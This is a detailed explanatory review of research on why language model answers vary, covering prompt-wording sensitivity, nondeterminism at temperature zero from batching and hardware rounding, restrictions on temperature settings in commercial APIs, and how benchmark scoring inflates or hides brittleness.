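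Near-ties also don't explain every change. At a temperature well above zero, they should make answers vary from run to run as well. In *When Stability Fails* (2026), models chose the top 20 genes from a list of borderline candidates. Some models gave nearly the same list every time they ran the same prompt, but their lists for two similar prompts had little in common. If the temperature was near zero, near-ties could still be the cause, because repeated runs might not reveal them. Otherwise, the rewording must have changed the scores substantially.

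### How one early token redirects a long answer

In a long reply, the near-tie that decides the answer may come well before the answer itself. For example, if a model asked to name the British head of state first writes that the current year is 2021 instead of 2024, it will probably answer Queen Elizabeth instead of King Charles.

In *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation*, Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues (2024) searched for such points in replies from GPT-3.5. At each position, they tried every alternative token that had a probability of at least 5%, sampled 30 continuations and recorded the final answers. On one question about an actress, the correct answer, Robin Tunney, was the most likely outcome until the 34th token. There the reply named Mia Sara instead, and almost every continuation from that point gave her as the answer. The model's confidence in the final answer was about 40%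 at the start of the reply and about 100% at the end. Checking only the probability of the last few tokens can therefore miss a near-tie.

Some of these forks looked trivial, such as one in an arithmetic problem where the result depended on whether the next token was an opening bracket or the word "by". The likely outcome changed suddenly in 43% of replies to MMLU questions, 63% of replies on a letter-joining task and none of the replies on a simple coin-flip task, though each task had only 30 questions.

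Bigelow and colleagues changed tokens in the reply, not the prompt, so applying their result to prompt wording is an inference. It is plausible because a rewording that changes which of two almost equally likely tokens the model picks early in a reply also changes all the text that follows. Small risks also add up. If a reply has ten points where a rewording has a 5% chance of redirecting it, the chance of at least one redirection is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. But a newer model that checks its working may correct an error introduced this way.

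### The distance between two prompts inside the model

Each layer of a language model turns the prompt into a long list of numbers, the hidden state, from which later layers calculate the next token's probability. Liu and Chu (2026), in *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity*, treat this probability as a mathematical function of the hidden state. Let *h*₀ be the hidden state for one prompt and *h*₁ the hidden state for a rewording. A first-order Taylor expansion replaces the curved function near *h*₀ with a straight-line approximation:

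log *P*(*y* | *h*₁) − log *P*(*y* | *h*₀) ≈ ∇ · (*h*₁ − *h*₀)

Here *y* is the next token and ∇ is the gradient, which lists how fast the log probability changes as each number in *h*₀ increases. The dot means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding the results. By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, that sum cannot be larger than the product of the lists' lengths:

|∇ · (*h*₁ − *h*₀)| ≤ ‖∇‖ × ‖*h*₁ − *h*₀‖

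The length of a list, written ‖·‖, is the square root of the sum of its squared entries.

A model could keep this upper bound low by giving prompts with the same meaning nearly identical hidden states. Liu and Chu tested 11 open models with at most 4 billion parameters and found that they did not cluster equivalent prompts this way. In Llama 3.2-3B, the distance between equivalent prompts grew from almost 0 to about 70 across the layers. The gradient shrank, but the product of the two still rose. In an image classifier that they trained for comparison, the hidden states of pictures of the same class moved closer together through most of the layers.

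That contrast is weaker than it looks, because Liu and Chu scaled the image vectors to a length of 1, so the distance between them could not exceed 2. A distance of 70 is clearly on another scale, and some of the growth may come from longer vectors rather than wider angles between them. The rise in the product is harder to explain this way, since stretching every vector would shrink the gradient by the same factor.

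In most comparisons, typing errors moved the hidden state further than changes in spacing or capitals did, and paraphrases moved it least. Misspelling a word changes its tokens, while a paraphrase keeps most of the prompt's tokens. Similarly, in the French results, typing errors reduced accuracy more than missing accents or apostrophes did under the heavier edits.

The probability can change little even when the bound is high, because the bound ignores direction. For example, a gradient of (0.3, 0.4) has length 0.5 and a difference between hidden states of (4, −3) has length 5, so the bound is 2.5, but the estimated change is 0.3 × 4 − 0.4 × 3 = 0. A difference of (3, 4) has the same length but gives an estimated change of 2.5. A high bound also doesn't show that the answer changes, since another option would have to become more probable than the first. The bound limits only the straight-line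 approximation, so the true change can exceed it when the prompts are far apart.

Liu and Chu therefore compared the bound with PromptSensiScore, an existing measure based on how often two prompts for the same question differ in whether the model answers correctly. Within each series, models with a higher average bound also had a higher score, though each series had only two or three models. They also copied the hidden state of one prompt into the calculation for another. In Qwen1.5-4B, copying it a quarter of the way through the layers reduced the average difference in log probability from 2.49 to 1.66, and copying it three quarters of the way through reduced the difference to 0.73. They read this as proof that distance causes sensitivity, but a later copy leaves less of the original prompt's own calculation in place, so some convergence was almost inevitable.

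Liu and Chu also examined the score of the correct option's letter across 12 templates, the standard text placed around each question. The template explained more of the variation in this score than the question did in every model except the two smallest versions of GPT-2. A template can change the score without changing the answer. Some templates end with "Answer:" and others end with the last option, so they differ in how likely any letter is to come next. If a template raises the scores of A, B, C and D equally, the model still chooses the same letter. That may be why Messing found that wording had such a small general effect on whether MMLU answers were right.

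### Combinations of words

Qin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions*, studied how combinations of words contribute to an answer. They hid different sets of words and recorded *v*, the log-odds of the correct answer. The interaction between two words is the effect they have together beyond their separate effects:

*I* = *v*(both) − *v*(first only) − *v*(second only) + *v*(neither)

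In "He is a green hand", the last two words together mean "a beginner". Suppose the log-odds of this reading are −3 with both words hidden, −2.8 with only "green" visible, −2.9 with only "hand" visible and 1 with both visible. The interaction is 1 + 2.8 + 2.9 − 3 = 3.7. The same method works for larger sets of words, and all the interactions plus a baseline add up exactly to the model's score.

When the heading "Answers" became "ANSWERS" in a test question about which animal does not lay eggs, a model changed its answer from dogs to chickens. The interaction between "lay" and "eggs" hardly changed, but the one between "NOT", "lay", "eggs" and "dogs" fell from 0.52 to −0.06. In the cases that Qin and colleagues plotted, 60% to 80% of the important interactions were unstable even though the output stayed the same. The output can stay the same because changes in opposite directions may cancel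 in the total.

The largest 3% to 5% of the interactions closely reproduced the model's scores, which is better evidence than the exact sum that the model works through these interactions. The exact sum does not prove this, because any function of hidden and visible words can be broken down this way.

Across 50 open models, Qin and colleagues link four factors to lower sensitivity:

- **Supervised fine-tuning:** further training on instructions and model responses.
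- **Larger size:** more parameters within the same series of models.
- **A dense design:** every parameter takes part in every calculation. A mixture-of-experts model sends each token through only some of its sub-networks.
- **Worked examples in the prompt:** for most models, the first example brought most of the benefit.

All four mainly stabilized interactions among a few words, while interactions involving more than two thirds of the words stayed unstable. The pattern also held for open-ended tasks and paraphrases. The evidence is strongest for worked examples, which the researchers could add without changing the model, whereas dense and mixture-of-experts models may differ in their training data as well as their design. Qin and colleagues suggest that a new wording may send tokens to different sub-networks, but this remains a hypothesis.

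### Conflicts between phrasings during training

Training a model on several phrasings of each task does not reliably remove its sensitivity to wording. In *Prompt-agnostic Language Models*, a master's thesis at the University of Potsdam, Sadrieh (2026) looks for a reason in the training process. A training gradient shows how to change each parameter to make the right answer more likely. Sadrieh calculated one for each phrasing of the same examples. For 57% of the parameters in Llama 3.2-1B, the gradients for at least two phrasings pointed in opposite directions. Averaging the gradients cancelled about a fifth of their size.

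The 57% figure overstates the conflict. If the signs were random, at least two of the five phrasings would disagree on 94% of the parameters. The gradients also pointed in broadly similar directions, with an average cosine similarity of 0.54, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means no relation.

Sadrieh adapted two methods for merging gradients. Suppose three phrasings produce changes of +3, +2 and −1 to one parameter. Ordinary training averages them to 1.33. Prompt-TIES first discards the smallest fifth of each phrasing's gradient entries, then chooses the sign with the larger total and averages only the values with that sign, which gives 2.5 here. Prompt-DARE instead discards a random fifth of the entries and rescales the rest.

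When Sadrieh trained all the parameters of two small models, both methods nearly halved the variance between phrasings of the same example. The advantage disappeared in two models with 8 billion parameters, which Sadrieh trained using LoRA, where only a small set of added parameters is trained. Model size and training method changed together, so it is unclear which one mattered. Even in the small models, scores under the worst phrasing barely improved, and greater consistency sometimes meant giving the same wrong answer every time.

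Training on many phrasings and examples shuffled together gave the highest accuracy in three of the four models but did not reliably reduce variance. A method called PPCL, which penalizes differences between the output probabilities for equivalent prompts, did best on Llama 3.1-8B, but on both Qwen models it did worse than training on a single phrasing. Targeted training can still have a large effect on a narrower task. In the medical study, it cut the share of flipped answers from 74% to 13% on one set of images.

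Gradient conflict has so far been more useful for guiding training than for explaining why models are sensitive to phrasing. The two Llama models had similar levels of conflict, but the smaller one was much more sensitive.

### Where the explanations agree and compete

Sometimes the prompt itself is vague. Xie, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Prompt Engineering*, collected answers from the model Qwen-plus to 12,000 instructions and ten variants of each, and had an LLM judge score them. Instructions with higher average scores also had less variable scores. Instructions with high, stable scores contained more technical terms and explicit directions. "Check the inputs" could refer to data types or to logic, while "Validate function parameters" is more specific. Adding such language reduced the variance in scores on coding tasks by 40.7%. But a more specific request is a different request,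 so this reduction does not show that the model became less sensitive to equivalent wordings. Scores near the top of a 100-point scale also have less room to vary.

These accounts are mostly compatible. A vague prompt can leave several answers with similar scores, a rewording can move the hidden state enough to change which answer scores highest, and a different early token can then change the rest of a long reply. When one answer scores far above the others, it can also stay the same despite internal changes, which would explain why interactions shift even when the answer doesn't.

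The accounts differ on what to fix. If distance between hidden states is the main cause, bringing those states together should help. A training method called CoIN does this, but in Sadrieh's comparison it rarely beat simple shuffling. The test is not decisive, because CoIN aligned the states at the end of the answer rather than the end of the prompt. The accounts also differ on templates, which Liu and Chu found had a large general effect on scores, whereas Sadrieh found that the best phrasing often depended on the example. On average, a fixed ranking of phrasings left 54% of the gap between the best and worst results unexplained.

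The evidence on model size is mixed too. Qin and colleagues found larger models less sensitive, but Sadrieh cites earlier work in which variation between prompts rose slightly from the 7-billion to the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 2's chat model. Yu and colleagues found that larger models lost less accuracy, but the quality of their probabilities did not always decline less. Larger models may often have wider gaps between answers but be no less affected by the wording itself.

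Most of this evidence comes from open models smaller than the leading ones, partly because measuring hidden states and gradients requires access to a model's internals. Outsiders can still test a closed model for near-ties by sending the same request many times. Rewording the request should change the most common answer more often when the answers split 60 to 40 than when they split 98 to 2.

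## Experiments that repeat the same request

A model can give different replies to the same request even at temperature zero, a setting that should make it repeat itself. The AI company Thinking Machines sent "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times to a large open model, Qwen3-235B, at temperature zero (*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, 2025). The model produced 80 different texts, and the most common one appeared only 78 times. All the replies began with the same 102 tokens, up to the date of Feynman's birth. Then 992 of them continued with "Queens, New York" and eight with "New York City". At least 72 of the 80 texts therefore came from the 992 "Queens" replies, which must have diverged from one another later.

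### Why temperature zero is not deterministic

Part of the cause is rounding, which can make a sum depend on the order in which the numbers are added. If a computer keeps only three significant digits, adding 4 to 1,000 gives 1,004, which it rounds to 1,000. Adding another 4 gives 1,000 again. But if it first adds 4 and 4, and then adds the 8 to 1,000, it gets 1,008, which it rounds to 1,010. Language models add up thousands of products at each step, often in a 16-bit number format called BF16 that keeps fewer than three significant decimal digits.

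A server processes many users' requests together in a batch to use its hardware efficiently, and the order of addition depends on the size of the batch. In a large batch, each core of the graphics processor (GPU) can work out complete sums on its own. In a small batch there may be fewer sums than cores, so the software splits each sum among several cores and combines the partial results, which changes the order of addition and therefore the rounding.

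The batch size depends on how many other people are using the service at that moment, which the user can neither see nor control. It affects only the last digits of the token scores, but that can change the output when two tokens are nearly tied. Other people's text does not enter the reply.

Thinking Machines argue that a model's calculation of the next token normally contains no operation whose result depends on which GPU core finishes first. When they multiplied the same two matrices 1,000 times on a GPU, the results were identical to the last bit. A server that received exactly the same requests from everyone would return the same replies. They are disputing a popular explanation for why replies vary, which is that GPU cores finish in an unpredictable order, so the additions happen in an unpredictable order too. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives this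 explanation, and Thinking Machines quote a passage from it as an example.

Thinking Machines' fix makes the software add in the same order whatever the batch size. With the fix, all 1,000 replies about Feynman were identical, but it slows generation. On the smaller Qwen3-8B, 1,000 replies of about 100 tokens took 26 seconds with the standard software, 55 seconds with the first version of the fix and 42 seconds with an improved one. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (Cooper, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) describes an alternative called LLM-42. It generates text with the fast, variable calculation, regularly checks the text against a slower fixed one and goes back if the two differ. The check slows only the requests that need identical output.

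### Different hardware

Thinking Machines' fix does not guarantee the same text on a different type of GPU. Yuan and colleagues measured how much hardware matters by running four open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, using greedy decoding. They tested 12 set-ups, covering every combination of two GPU types, two or four GPUs, and three batch sizes.

The largest effect was on AIME'24, a test of 30 competition mathematics problems. The accuracy of one reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, had a standard deviation of 9 percentage points across the twelve set-ups. This is the "up to 9% variation" in the paper's abstract, which is easy to mistake for the gap between the best and worst scores. With that standard deviation, the best and worst of twelve scores must differ by at least 17 points, which is six or more problems on this test. On the 500 problems of MATH500, the same model's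 standard deviation was only 1 point, because many more of the changes in individual answers cancelled out.

The two models that did not write out long reasoning varied by less than 2 points on AIME'24. Long replies contain more near-ties between candidate tokens. In one example, "know" was more likely than "have" under one set-up (49.75% to 43.91%), but "have" was very slightly more likely under another (46.65% to 46.64%).

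Using 32-bit numbers removed nearly all of this variation. For the same reasoning model, the share of MATH500 problems on which the replies diverged fell from over 90% to 2.2%. But 32-bit calculation doubles the memory and time required. As a compromise, Yuan and colleagues built LayerCast, which stores the model in 16 bits and calculates in 32. Cooper and colleagues found that LayerCast reduces the differences but doesn't eliminate them. For each of the seven calculations they tested, at least two of the three GPU types gave different numbers. Their own software fixes the order of addition in matrix multiplications, which make up most of the computation. It gave identical results for these multiplications on all three GPU types and ran between 1.17 and 3.1 times as fast as LayerCast.

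Cooper and colleagues also traced an apparent hardware effect to the date in the prompt. The standard template for Llama 3.2 puts the current date into the system prompt. When a series of runs continued past midnight, the later runs received a different prompt, and up to 37.6% of prompts seemed to diverge between GPUs that otherwise agreed. They fixed the date for all the experiments they reported.

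### Commercial services

Users of a commercial service usually don't know which hardware is processing their requests. Atil, Aykent and colleagues (2024), in *Non-Determinism of "Deterministic" LLM Settings*, tested five models through such services on eight multiple-choice tasks. They ran each task ten times at temperature zero with a fixed seed, the number that starts the random draws. Accuracy on the same task differed by up to 15 percentage points between the best and worst runs.

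The changes on individual questions were larger. GPT-4o answered 88% of the college mathematics questions correctly at least once, but only 44% correctly every time. Its median score was 69%. Mixtral-8x7B, the weakest case, answered 75% correctly at least once and 3% correctly every time.

The total agreement rate depends heavily on whether you compare whole replies or only the chosen options. In a task about humorous changes to the names of bands and films, GPT-4o wrote the same text all ten times on none of the questions, but it chose the same option all ten times on 95% of them. On college mathematics, the figures were 0% for the text and 50% for the option. Differences in the text alone may not bother a human reader, but they can break a program that expects a fixed format.

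Atil and colleagues could only speculate about the cause, but two of their side experiments fit the later explanation about batches. Llama-3-8B gave identical results each time they ran it on their own GPUs without the usual methods for speeding up a server. A version of GPT-3.5 they had trained further was also more stable, perhaps because no other customers were using it.

Newer models also vary between runs. *Validating Formal Specifications with LLM-generated Test Cases* (2025) reports three runs in which GPT-5 wrote test cases for 43 software requirements. In each run, about 96% of the test cases were valid, but the number of valid cases changed for ten of the requirements. Three runs are few, since an outcome with a 20% chance will fail to appear in three runs about half the time. A larger study by Zhou and colleagues (2026), summarized in tairc's *How Repeated Runs Expose Instability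 Hidden by a Single Demo*, gave 100 programming problems to 16 models, five times under each of two prompts. The average success rate was up to 17.8 percentage points higher than the share of problems solved in every run, and some closely matched models changed places depending on which measure was used. The average matters mainly to users who can test the code and try again, while users who act on a single answer need to know the share solved in every run.

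### What greedy decoding hides

Perfect agreement between greedy runs shows that the calculation is reproducible, but not whether the options had similar probabilities. Suppose that engineers remove every rounding difference. A model that gives "negotiate" a probability of 51% and "go to court" 49% will then tell the tenant to negotiate in all of a hundred greedy runs, and so will a model that gives "negotiate" 99% and "go to court" 1%. Sampling a hundred times at a temperature of 1 distinguishes the two models, because the first will recommend court about 49 times and the second about once.

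Greedy decoding can produce an answer that the model usually does not give. If sampled replies begin with "Negotiate" 40% of the time, "Sue" 30% and "Court" 30%, greedy decoding always begins with "Negotiate", although 60% of them recommend legal action.

Yuan and colleagues also sampled replies at a temperature of 0.7 and averaged the scores over several runs. For the reasoning model that varied so much on AIME'24, the average of 16 runs had a standard deviation of 1.7 points across six set-ups. If the runs were independent, a single run would have a standard deviation of about 7 points, close to the 9 points under greedy decoding. So for long chains of reasoning, greedy decoding varied across set-ups about as much as a single random sample. With 64 runs, the standard deviation of the average fell to 0.4 points. Yuan and colleagues recommend sampling several times and reporting the average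 with error bars, or using 32-bit numbers if there is only one greedy run.

### Varying the temperature

When the answer is a single token, the sampling formula makes repeated answers agree less at higher temperatures. With the scores given earlier for the tenant's three options, two replies agree 77% of the time at a temperature of 0.5, 51% at 1 and 39% at 2. We therefore learn little from an experiment that finds less agreement at higher temperatures.

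Raising the temperature can lower or raise accuracy, depending on which option is correct. If the correct option is B, which the model chooses most often, accuracy falls from 87% to 67% and then to 51%. If it is A, accuracy rises from 12% to 24% and then to 31%. On a test that contains both kinds of question, these changes partly cancel out, which may help explain why temperature accounted for less than 5% of the variance in Messing's study of safety ratings.

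In a longer task, an early choice can affect everything that follows. In *Same Prompt, Different Outcomes*, Cui and Alexander (2026) gave six models 3,718 records of public appointments in the Canadian province of New Brunswick. The models had to write code that combined 12 yearly files, identified reappointments, calculated the reappointment rate for each department and year, tested whether the rate was related to the number of appointments, and drew a chart. Cui and Alexander gave the five steps either all at once or one after another, and used temperatures of 0, 0.3, 0.7 and 1. They ran each combination of model, prompting method and temperature ten times, for a total of 480 attempts. GPT-5-mini does not accept a temperature setting, so all 80 of its attempts used the default of 1.

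Temperature had no consistent relationship with whether the code ran successfully. The prompting method could matter far more. Gemini Flash 3 completed every attempt when it received all the steps at once and none when it received them separately, because its code for the second step always mishandled a file path.

Even with identical settings, the models' estimates of the relationship differed in size and sometimes in direction. Most attempts found no statistically significant relationship, as did a human analysis. But a few attempts with the single prompt had t-statistics (the estimate divided by its standard error) large enough to suggest one. Cui and Alexander report that conclusions could differ even at temperature zero.

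The estimates formed clusters, which suggests that the models analysed the data in a few distinct ways. Some left out files or read the years differently. Some sorted tied records in another order, which changed who counted as a first appointment. Some kept records with no department, while others dropped them. The instructions left several of these choices open, so part of the variation comes from the task. Human analysts vary in similar ways. In an earlier study that Cui and Alexander cite, 29 teams used the same data to test whether football referees give more red cards to players with darker skin. Twenty teams found a significant effect and nine did not.

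Cui and Alexander recommend running such an analysis several times and looking at the distribution of results. But averaging the clusters would be a poor way to reach a conclusion, because the average of an analysis that drops incomplete records and one that keeps them matches neither. It is better to find the choice that separates the clusters and decide how to make it. The study covered only one task, and the models could not inspect and correct their results, whereas programming agents now routinely do so.

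### Models that no longer accept a temperature

Temperature experiments are becoming impossible on the leading commercial models. Anthropic's migration guide says that Claude Opus 4.7 and later models return an error if a request changes temperature, top-p or top-k (a limit on the number of candidate tokens) from the default. *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026), a review of research on AI-written code, describes similar restrictions at other companies. AWS's *Claude Fable 5* gives the rules for Amazon's cloud. Google Cloud's *Content generation parameters* still includes an example that sets temperature to zero for Gemini 3.5 Flash, but the software developer Vincent Schmalbach, citing Google's migration guide, reports that two other Google models ignore the setting.

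| Model | Can the user set the temperature? | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 and later models, including Opus 5 | No, any value except the default causes an error | Anthropic |
| Claude Fable 5 on Amazon's cloud | No, it must be 1 or left out | AWS |
| GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol | No | OpenAI |
| GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna | Only with reasoning effort set to "none" | OpenAI |
| Gemini 4 Argon | No, the service ignores the setting | *Beyond Passing Tests* |
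| Gemini 3.6 Flash, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | No, the service ignores the setting | Schmalbach |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | Yes, in Google's example | Google Cloud |

An ignored temperature setting is more dangerous than an error because the model will look insensitive to temperature. In a similar case from Epoch AI, the effort setting never reached the provider, so the model looked insensitive to effort.

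The restrictions also make comparisons between models uneven. *Distractor-Aware Truncation* (2026), a study of long prompts, requested temperature zero for every call. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.6 accepted the setting, but Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 rejected it and ran at their defaults, so their scores include sampling noise that the others lack. In *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?*, Igoe, Grand and colleagues (2026) compared Claude Opus 5 with GPT-5.6 Sol using the same prompts, high reasoning effort and a budget of 24,000 tokens for both, but none of these settings controls the randomness of sampling.

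*Wrong and More Confident* (2026), a study of models taking a graduate economics exam, points out that inconsistent answers also mean different things on different models. If a model applies a temperature setting of zero, changes between runs must come from something other than deliberate sampling, such as the batch size. If it does not, ordinary sampling is enough to explain them.

### What users can still vary

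Users can repeat a request even when they cannot set the temperature. *Answering the persona, not the person* (2026) used models to simulate survey respondents and could not set a temperature for GPT-5-mini. It collected a second set of answers three days after the main study began and measured how much the model's answers varied. Variation between such repeats includes both sampling and any effects of the hardware, and the repeats cannot separate the two.

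The number of repeats limits what these experiments can show. If ten replies all recommend negotiation, the model could still recommend something else up to 26% of the time, because an answer it gives 74% of the time would appear ten times in a row in about 5% of experiments. With 30 identical replies, that upper limit falls to about 10%.

Reasoning effort is also adjustable, and on Claude Opus 5 it ranges from "low" to "max". Varying it is not a substitute for varying temperature, because effort can change which answer is most likely. A study of effort also needs several repeats of every question at each level. Setting Opus 4.7 and Opus 5 both to "high" does not hold effort constant, because Anthropic changed the number of tokens behind each level between the two versions. On Claude Fable 5.1, users cannot turn reasoning off.

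Token probabilities would show a near-tie without repeating the request, but OpenAI tells developers not to request them when reasoning is on. People who run open models on their own machines still have all these controls. They can use greedy decoding with a fixed batch size, which should give identical replies, then vary the batch size to measure the effect of rounding, and then raise the temperature to see how close the model's decisions were.

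## Experiments that change wording and format

The first large experiments on wording and format, several of which Sadrieh reviews, appeared when researchers usually tested a model with a single prompt. In *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design* (2024), Sclar and colleagues changed only details such as separators, capital letters and spacing, and found performance gaps of up to 76 percentage points between formats with the same meaning. Mizrahi and colleagues (2024) evaluated 20 models on 39 tasks, using 6.5 million instances in all, and found that paraphrasing the instructions changed both the models' scores and their ranking. Cao and colleagues (2024) found a gap of 45 points between the best and worst prompts for the largest Llama 2 chat model.

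These figures made prompt sensitivity widely known, but they come from old models, and the 76 points is the largest gap found, not a typical one. Researchers have since tested how much of the effect came from the scoring and how much remains in newer models.

### How much came from the scoring

In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) argue that much of the reported sensitivity to prompts was an artifact of rigid scoring. They tested four open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, along with GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4.1-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash. The six benchmarks included science, mathematics, questions about stories and short factual questions. They used GPT-4o to help write 12 templates for each benchmark, varying the instructions, the option labels and the way of asking for an answer. All the models used greedy decoding.

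For the multiple-choice tests, Hua and colleagues first used log-likelihood scoring, a common method that takes the option to which the model assigns the highest probability as its answer, without having the model generate any text. On ARC-Challenge, a test of school science, Gemma-2 scored from 25%, about what guessing would score, to 90% depending on the template, with a standard deviation of 28 percentage points. Changing only the option labels, from letters to numbers, reversed the ranking of the four open models.

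Hua and colleagues then had the models write out their answers and used Gemini 2.0 Flash to judge whether each one matched the correct answer. Gemma-2's standard deviation fell to 0.005, or half a percentage point. The rankings of the four open models also became more alike across templates. Their average Spearman correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings and −1 for reversed ones, rose from 0.30 to 0.92. Using GPT-4o-mini as the judge gave nearly the same results.

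The paper reports a range of 0.17 and a standard deviation of 0.005 for Gemma-2's accuracy under the LLM judge, which cannot both be right. Twelve scores with that range have a standard deviation of at least about 0.035, the value when one score lies at each end and the other ten lie exactly halfway between. A range of 0.017 would fit, so the most likely explanation is a misplaced decimal point.

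Hua and colleagues argue that rigid scoring rejects correct answers phrased in unexpected words. This explanation fits the story questions, where the original method counted the words an answer shared with the reference answer. It does not fit ARC, because log-likelihood scoring does not use a written answer. On ARC, they changed both how the model answered and how they marked the answer, so the improvement may come mainly from letting the model write out its answer. *Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?* provides further evidence against log-likelihood scoring. Allowing several phrasings of each option narrowed the gap between English and Spanish scores, even in open models with 70 to 120 billion parameters.

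Scores can also be stable without an LLM judge. On the mathematics test, the average correlation between rankings was 0.96 both with the judge and with software that recognized equivalent expressions.

Results on harder questions limit the paper's conclusion. For each benchmark, people marked one model's answers to 50 questions under all 12 templates. On GPQA-Diamond, Gemma-2's answers were consistently right or consistently wrong for only 52% of the questions. The figure was 86% on ARC and, for GPT-4.1-mini, 68% on the mathematics test. Agreement across all 12 templates is a strict requirement. If each template had an independent 5% chance of changing the result, agreement would fall to 54%. Still, people marked these answers, so rigid scoring cannot explain the changes.

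Part of the improvement in the GPQA-Diamond rankings also comes from a change in which models were compared. The average correlation rose from 0.15 to 0.90, but the 0.90 includes the three commercial models, which log-likelihood scoring had left out. For the four open models alone, it rose only to 0.50.

### Answers that the scoring program cannot read

Mehta (2026), in *Format Sensitivity Index*, measured scoring failures directly. Four models from 2024 answered questions from seven tests in five formats, and Mehta recorded their accuracy and how often a program could extract an answer from their replies. The average spread in accuracy between formats was 76 points for Phi-4 and 2 points for the much larger Qwen-2.5-72B.

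One format required JSON with no extra markup, but Phi-4 began 85% of these replies with a code-block marker. The program could read only 2.8% of the replies, and accuracy was 0.7%. Across all models, tests and formats, a 10-point rise in the share of readable replies went with a rise of about 8 points in accuracy. That is roughly the rise to expect if unreadable replies count as wrong and most readable ones are right. Mehta also limited replies to 24 tokens, which made failures more likely because one format required reasoning before the answer.

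A prompt can cause such failures by itself. *Programs-of-Layers in LLMs through the Lens of Cortical Areas* (2026) reused an instruction that used the placeholder "ANSWER" to show where the answer should go. In 43.8% of its replies, Qwen3-8B copied the placeholder instead of giving an answer. In *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* (2026), GPT-4.1-nano began several replies with "Likely a typo..." although the prompt had asked for only the chosen option. A program that reads only the first letter would mark such a reply wrong.

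Whether an unreadable reply is a real failure depends on the purpose. A company that feeds the output into a database cannot use broken JSON, even if the answer inside it is good. The same failure is an artifact for a researcher who wants to know how much science the model has learned.

### Fifteen changes to the same questions

*Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) is the broadest recent test. Its October 2026 version covers Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5 and six open models from the Llama and Qwen families. It applies 15 changes of four kinds to six multiple-choice tests, including MMLU and GPQA. The changes damage words or the spaces between them, pad the start and end of the prompt with characters, add material such as a persona or an emotional phrase, or paraphrase the question.

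The next table gives the average change in score, in percentage points, for the two commercial models.

| Change to the prompt | Claude Opus 4.5 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| None (average score) | 78.6% | 74.0% |
| **Words and spacing** | | |
| Typing errors in about half the words | −4.3 | −9.3 |
| Common short words deleted | −4.6 | −8.3 |
| Runs of extra spaces inserted | −6.5 | −4.5 |
| Spaces added around punctuation | −0.2 | −3.7 |
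| Some words joined together | −1.9 | −3.8 |
| Some words split | −1.9 | −3.6 |
| **Padding at both ends** | | |
| Five quotation marks | −1.9 | −0.8 |
| Five spaces | +1.5 | +0.8 |
| Five line breaks | +1.0 | −0.1 |
| **Added material** | | |
| A persona | −1.0 | −4.0 |
| An emotional phrase | −0.6 | −4.1 |
| An explanatory paraphrase | −1.6 | −4.8 |
| **Paraphrase** | | |
| Different words | −0.1 | −4.8 |
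| Different sentence structure | −0.4 | −5.7 |
| Free rewording | +0.1 | −4.6 |

Paraphrasing barely changed Claude's average score, while damaged words lowered it by several points. The open models showed the same pattern, although padding sharply lowered the scores of some. Romanou and colleagues suggest that GPT-4o's paraphrases may make questions easier by making their language more standard, so a person's rewording could lower scores more.

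The paper's summary figures give the largest loss within each kind of change. For damaged words, Claude's largest loss was 6.5 points, while its average over the six changes of this kind was 3.2. Across all 15 changes, Claude lost 1.5 points on average and GPT-5 lost 4.1. The loss of about 21 points in the paper's abstract is also an extreme, from the smallest Llama model with quotation marks around the prompt.

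The typing errors were also severe, affecting half the words in some versions. The tenant's question might then begin "I retned a flat for thrre years. Teh landlord is keepign...". Three experts and an LLM judge checked that the damaged questions kept the information needed to answer them, and the judge found only five failures in 2,400 cases. But the experts saw the original next to the damaged version, which makes garbled words much easier to recognize, so the study does not show how well people would answer from the damaged text alone.

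A single change altered the ranking of the six open models in 63% of cases. A swap between two neighbouring models is enough to count as an altered ranking, and it leaves a Spearman correlation of 0.94. The average correlation between the original and changed rankings was 0.91 with spaces around punctuation, 0.82 with typing errors, 0.67 with quotation marks and 0.63 with line breaks. These results are for prompts without worked examples. With worked examples, every correlation was above 0.9 except those for the three kinds of padding.

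Romanou and colleagues ran each condition only once, so they could not check how often the ranking would change if they repeated the original test. They also found that the changes accounted for roughly half of the variance in correctness for most open models and more than a quarter for the commercial ones. They call these shares an upper bound because, with single runs, the shares include run-to-run variation. The shares also depend on the list of changes, and a harsher list would raise them. As in the earlier four-question example, a large share does not mean that the average score moved much.

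### Whether unreadable answers explain part of the loss

Romanou and colleagues asked each model to put its choice inside an answer tag, and their program read only what was in the tag. A model that chose correctly but omitted the tag therefore got no credit.

With worked examples in the prompt, Llama 3.1-8B, the weakest model, scored 33% on the original questions, 16% with an added persona and 11% with quotation marks. Random guessing would score much higher than 11% on these tests, which mostly have four or five options. The score was probably so low because many replies contained no readable answer.

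The evidence for Claude is less clear. A separate analysis of typing errors, deleted words and extra spaces excluded questions with unreadable answers. In that analysis, Claude lost 2.8 points without step-by-step reasoning, compared with an average of 5.1 points for the same three changes in the main results. Either the unreadable answers or the weighting could explain the difference. The separate analysis pooled all the questions, so the largest tests counted most, and typing errors lowered Claude's score by only about 2 points on MMLU, a very large test.

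Oddly, GPT-5 lost between 3.6 and 5.7 points under each of ten very different changes, from spaces around punctuation to a complete rewording. Such similar losses suggest a common cause, perhaps in how those runs were set up or scored. GPT-5 also scored lower on the original questions than the smallest Qwen model, which has 4 billion parameters and scored 75.7%. Romanou and colleagues ran GPT-5 with minimal reasoning and describe its results as a lower bound on its performance, so its losses are weak evidence of how it would respond to these changes at its normal settings. The share of unreadable replies under each change would show how much of the loss came from the scoring.

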